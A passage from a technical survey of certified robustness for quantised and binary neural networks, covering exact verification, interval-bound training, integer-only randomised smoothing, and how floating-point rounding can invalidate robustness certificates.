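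Jia and Rinard round each pixel x to the nearest multiple of a step s before the first layer. The formula then only has to encode the whole numbers that x/s can round to, using one true-or-false variable for each value beyond the lowest. At a budget of ε = 8/255, a pixel in the middle of the brightness range can take 17 values if s = 1/255, which requires 16 variables. If s = 2ε, it can take only two values, which requires one variable.

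This rounding simplifies the proof but doesn't remove the perturbation, so the network's robustness has to come from the layers after the rounding. An attacker can push any input within ε of a threshold across it, and when thresholds are 2ε apart, that includes every input between the outermost thresholds. On MNIST, a step of 0.6 would put thresholds at 0.3 and 0.9. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 could then darken a white pixel to 0.7 and change its level, whereas a single threshold at 0.5 would have protected it.

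### How much PGD misses

Exact verification also shows how many adversarial images an attack misses. On the binary MNIST network at ε = 0.3, PGD left 87.90% of images correctly classified, but the solver lowered this by ten percentage points by finding adversarial images that PGD had missed. PGD missed about as many on the real-valued network, so binary activations are not the only possible cause.

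The choice of substitute gradient made a larger difference. Jia and Rinard trained the same CIFAR-10 design with several substitutes, each time using the same one for training and for attack:

| Substitute for the step | Clean | PGD | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity between −1 and 1, zero outside | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| tanh | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| tanh, with its steepness chosen each epoch to strengthen PGD | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |
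| The same, with some adversarial images from the solver | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% |

The first three networks have similar scores in the PGD column, although the third is almost twice as robust as the first. PGD overstated robust accuracy by a factor of two with the first substitute, which is a common choice for training binary networks. For the network in the last row, the solver supplied adversarial training images during the final ten epochs wherever PGD had failed to find one.

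The solver can also check properties that are awkward to test with a gradient attack. Jia and Rinard combined their two MNIST networks into a system that rejects an image when the networks disagree, so an attack succeeds only if both produce the same wrong label. With perturbations of up to 0.3, an attack could succeed on 17.21% of images, compared with 22.41% for the better network alone. Clean accuracy fell to 93.32%.

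### Training with interval bounds

Interval bounds are usually too loose to certify a network that was not trained to keep them tight. Certified training makes the bounds part of the loss. For each image, Lechner and colleagues compute the lower limit of the true class's score and the upper limit of every other class's score, and add a penalty wherever an upper limit exceeds that lower limit. They pass gradients through the rounding unchanged and raise the perturbation budget gradually from zero during training.

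Their networks use 8-bit weights and activations. The table gives certified accuracy for perturbations of up to one step and up to four steps in 8-bit pixel value. Weight decay is a training setting that keeps weights small.

| Dataset | Clean | 1 step | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, strong weight decay | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
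| CIFAR-10, medium weight decay | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10, weak weight decay | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

Earlier logical methods for networks with several bits certified at most 53% on MNIST and 36% on Fashion-MNIST at four steps. They were also slower, taking more than three hours per image on average for an 8-bit network, and 90 seconds on MNIST for a later 6-bit one. Bounding a layer takes only two weighted sums per neuron, one for the centre of the range and one for its width, and graphics processors compute these sums quickly.

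Four steps is still a small budget, about a nineteenth of the usual one for MNIST and half the usual one for CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-10 network was either accurate or certifiable, but not both. Lechner and colleagues attribute this to the limited range of a quantised activation. The bounds can reach the top and bottom of the range even when the actual activations do not, and beyond those points the gradient is zero, so training stalls. The problem would probably be worse for a ternary activation, which has a much shorter range.

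In theory, step activations have one advantage over continuous ones, which is that they let a network's output jump between labels. If inputs at −2, 0 and 2 have labels −1, +1 and −1, and the perturbation budget is 1, the boxes around neighbouring inputs meet at −1 and 1, where a continuous output would have to approach both labels at once. Lechner and colleagues prove that a robust quantised network always exists for single-number inputs at least 2ε apart. The proof does not extend to images, and it does not show that training would find such a network.

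### Smoothing with integer noise

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without tracking activations through the network. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small perturbation of the image only slightly changes the probability of each answer, so it cannot change the returned answer if the majority is large enough.

The usual noise is continuous, which requires floating-point numbers. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, use Gaussian noise restricted to a grid, so that an 8-bit network can do the whole calculation in integers. If p is a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer, the certified ℓ2 radius is

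R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the scale of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution. The proof treats the noise as having the same distribution in every direction. That is exact for continuous Gaussian noise and very nearly true on a fine grid.

The procedure estimates p from 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying an image that is not robust. On a desktop computer this took 55.8 seconds per image, compared with 194.4 seconds for the floating-point version. Lin, Lou and colleagues report accuracy close to the floating-point version's, with small losses in a few cases. They calculate certified accuracy only over the images on which the procedure gave an answer, so their figure can exceed the certified share of the whole test set.

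An ℓ2 certificate translates poorly into the budgets used here. A perturbation that changes all N pixel values by ε has an ℓ2 size of ε√N, so a radius R guarantees only

ε = R/√N

For CIFAR-10, √3,072 is about 55. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, p is about 99.993% and R is about 3.8σ. The table shows what that best case is worth at the four noise levels in their tests, taking Φ as the normal distribution:

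| Noise σ | Largest ℓ2 radius | Largest ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.1/255 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 4.4/255 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 8.8/255 |
| 1.0 | 3.81 | 17.5/255 |

Certifying the usual 8/255 with σ = 0.5 would require the network to give the same answer on at least 99.975% of noisy copies, with the noise's standard deviation equal to half the brightness range. For MNIST at 0.3, the required radius is 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, so σ would have to be at least 2.2, more than twice the brightness range.

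### Certified networks in 2026

Recent work on certified training still uses the perturbation budgets of 2020. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests a seven-layer convolutional network at 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST and at 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In distillation, a network learns partly from the outputs of a trained teacher network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also uses distillation to train ReLU networks with certificates at 2/255.

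The latter describes Lipschitz-based methods as the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at 8/255, the standard CIFAR-10 budget. They limit how much the network can amplify any change in its input. A step function has no finite limit of this kind, so these methods do not carry over directly to quantised activations. The binary network's narrow lead at that budget in 2020 was over another exactly verified network, not a Lipschitz-based one.

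On MNIST with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.1, the two-level pixel rounding of Chen and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 96.43%, higher than either network that Jia and Rinard compare. At 0.3, both of those networks have a higher certified accuracy than the pixel rounding.

Certified networks are still small compared with the leading networks on RobustBench. Proofs also require a lot of computation without a special design. For exact verification on datasets other than MNIST, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used a cluster with four Nvidia H100 processors in each node.

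### When computer arithmetic breaks a proof

Most proofs describe a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after nearly every operation. The rounding error is usually tiny, but a threshold can enlarge it to a full quantisation level. Take a neuron that outputs 1 if the sum of its inputs exceeds 0.6, and 0 otherwise, and let the inputs be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The exact sum is 0.6, so the output is 0. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, so the output is 1, but adding the last two inputs first gives 0.6, so the output is 0. With a ReLU instead of the threshold, the output error would be only about 10⁻¹⁶.

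Floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's certificates even for networks without step functions. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked small ReLU networks that a complete verifier, MIPVerify, had certified at 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

1. Darken a certified image until it is only just certified, so that reducing its brightness by a further 10⁻⁷ or less would lose the certificate.
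2. Use the verifier to find the perturbed image on which the network is closest to an error.
3. Make random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of that image, staying within the budget, until the running program misclassifies it.

The experiment covered 32 images from each dataset and five ways of computing the convolutions, for 320 cases in total. The attack succeeded in 82 of them, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. The most vulnerable was a fast method that reorders the arithmetic, where the attack succeeded on 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images. These figures do not estimate how often an ordinary certificate is wrong, because the attack moves each image to the edge of what the verifier accepts.

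CROWN, an incomplete verifier, got some accidental protection from its looser bounds. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. It still failed when Jia and Rinard could design the network's weights as well as the image. Certifying a slightly larger budget than necessary may help in practice, but they point out that it guarantees nothing without a bound on the arithmetic error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) continues to study the problem, with counterexamples on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

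A certificate for a floating-point network does not transfer to a quantised copy of it. Lechner and colleagues cite earlier work in which verified networks became vulnerable after quantisation, so the proof must cover the deployed version.

Quantising both weights and activations can remove the arithmetic error altogether. If all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the error is always less than s₀s₁/2, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. With 8-bit pixels and weights of −1 and +1, the spacing s₀s₁ is 1/255, far larger than the usual error.

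The polarising front end rounds its activations but not its filter weights, so its sums have no such spacing. For Proposition 1 to hold on a real computer, each clean sum has to be further from every threshold than

ε‖w‖₁ + E

where E is the largest error the computer can make in the sum.
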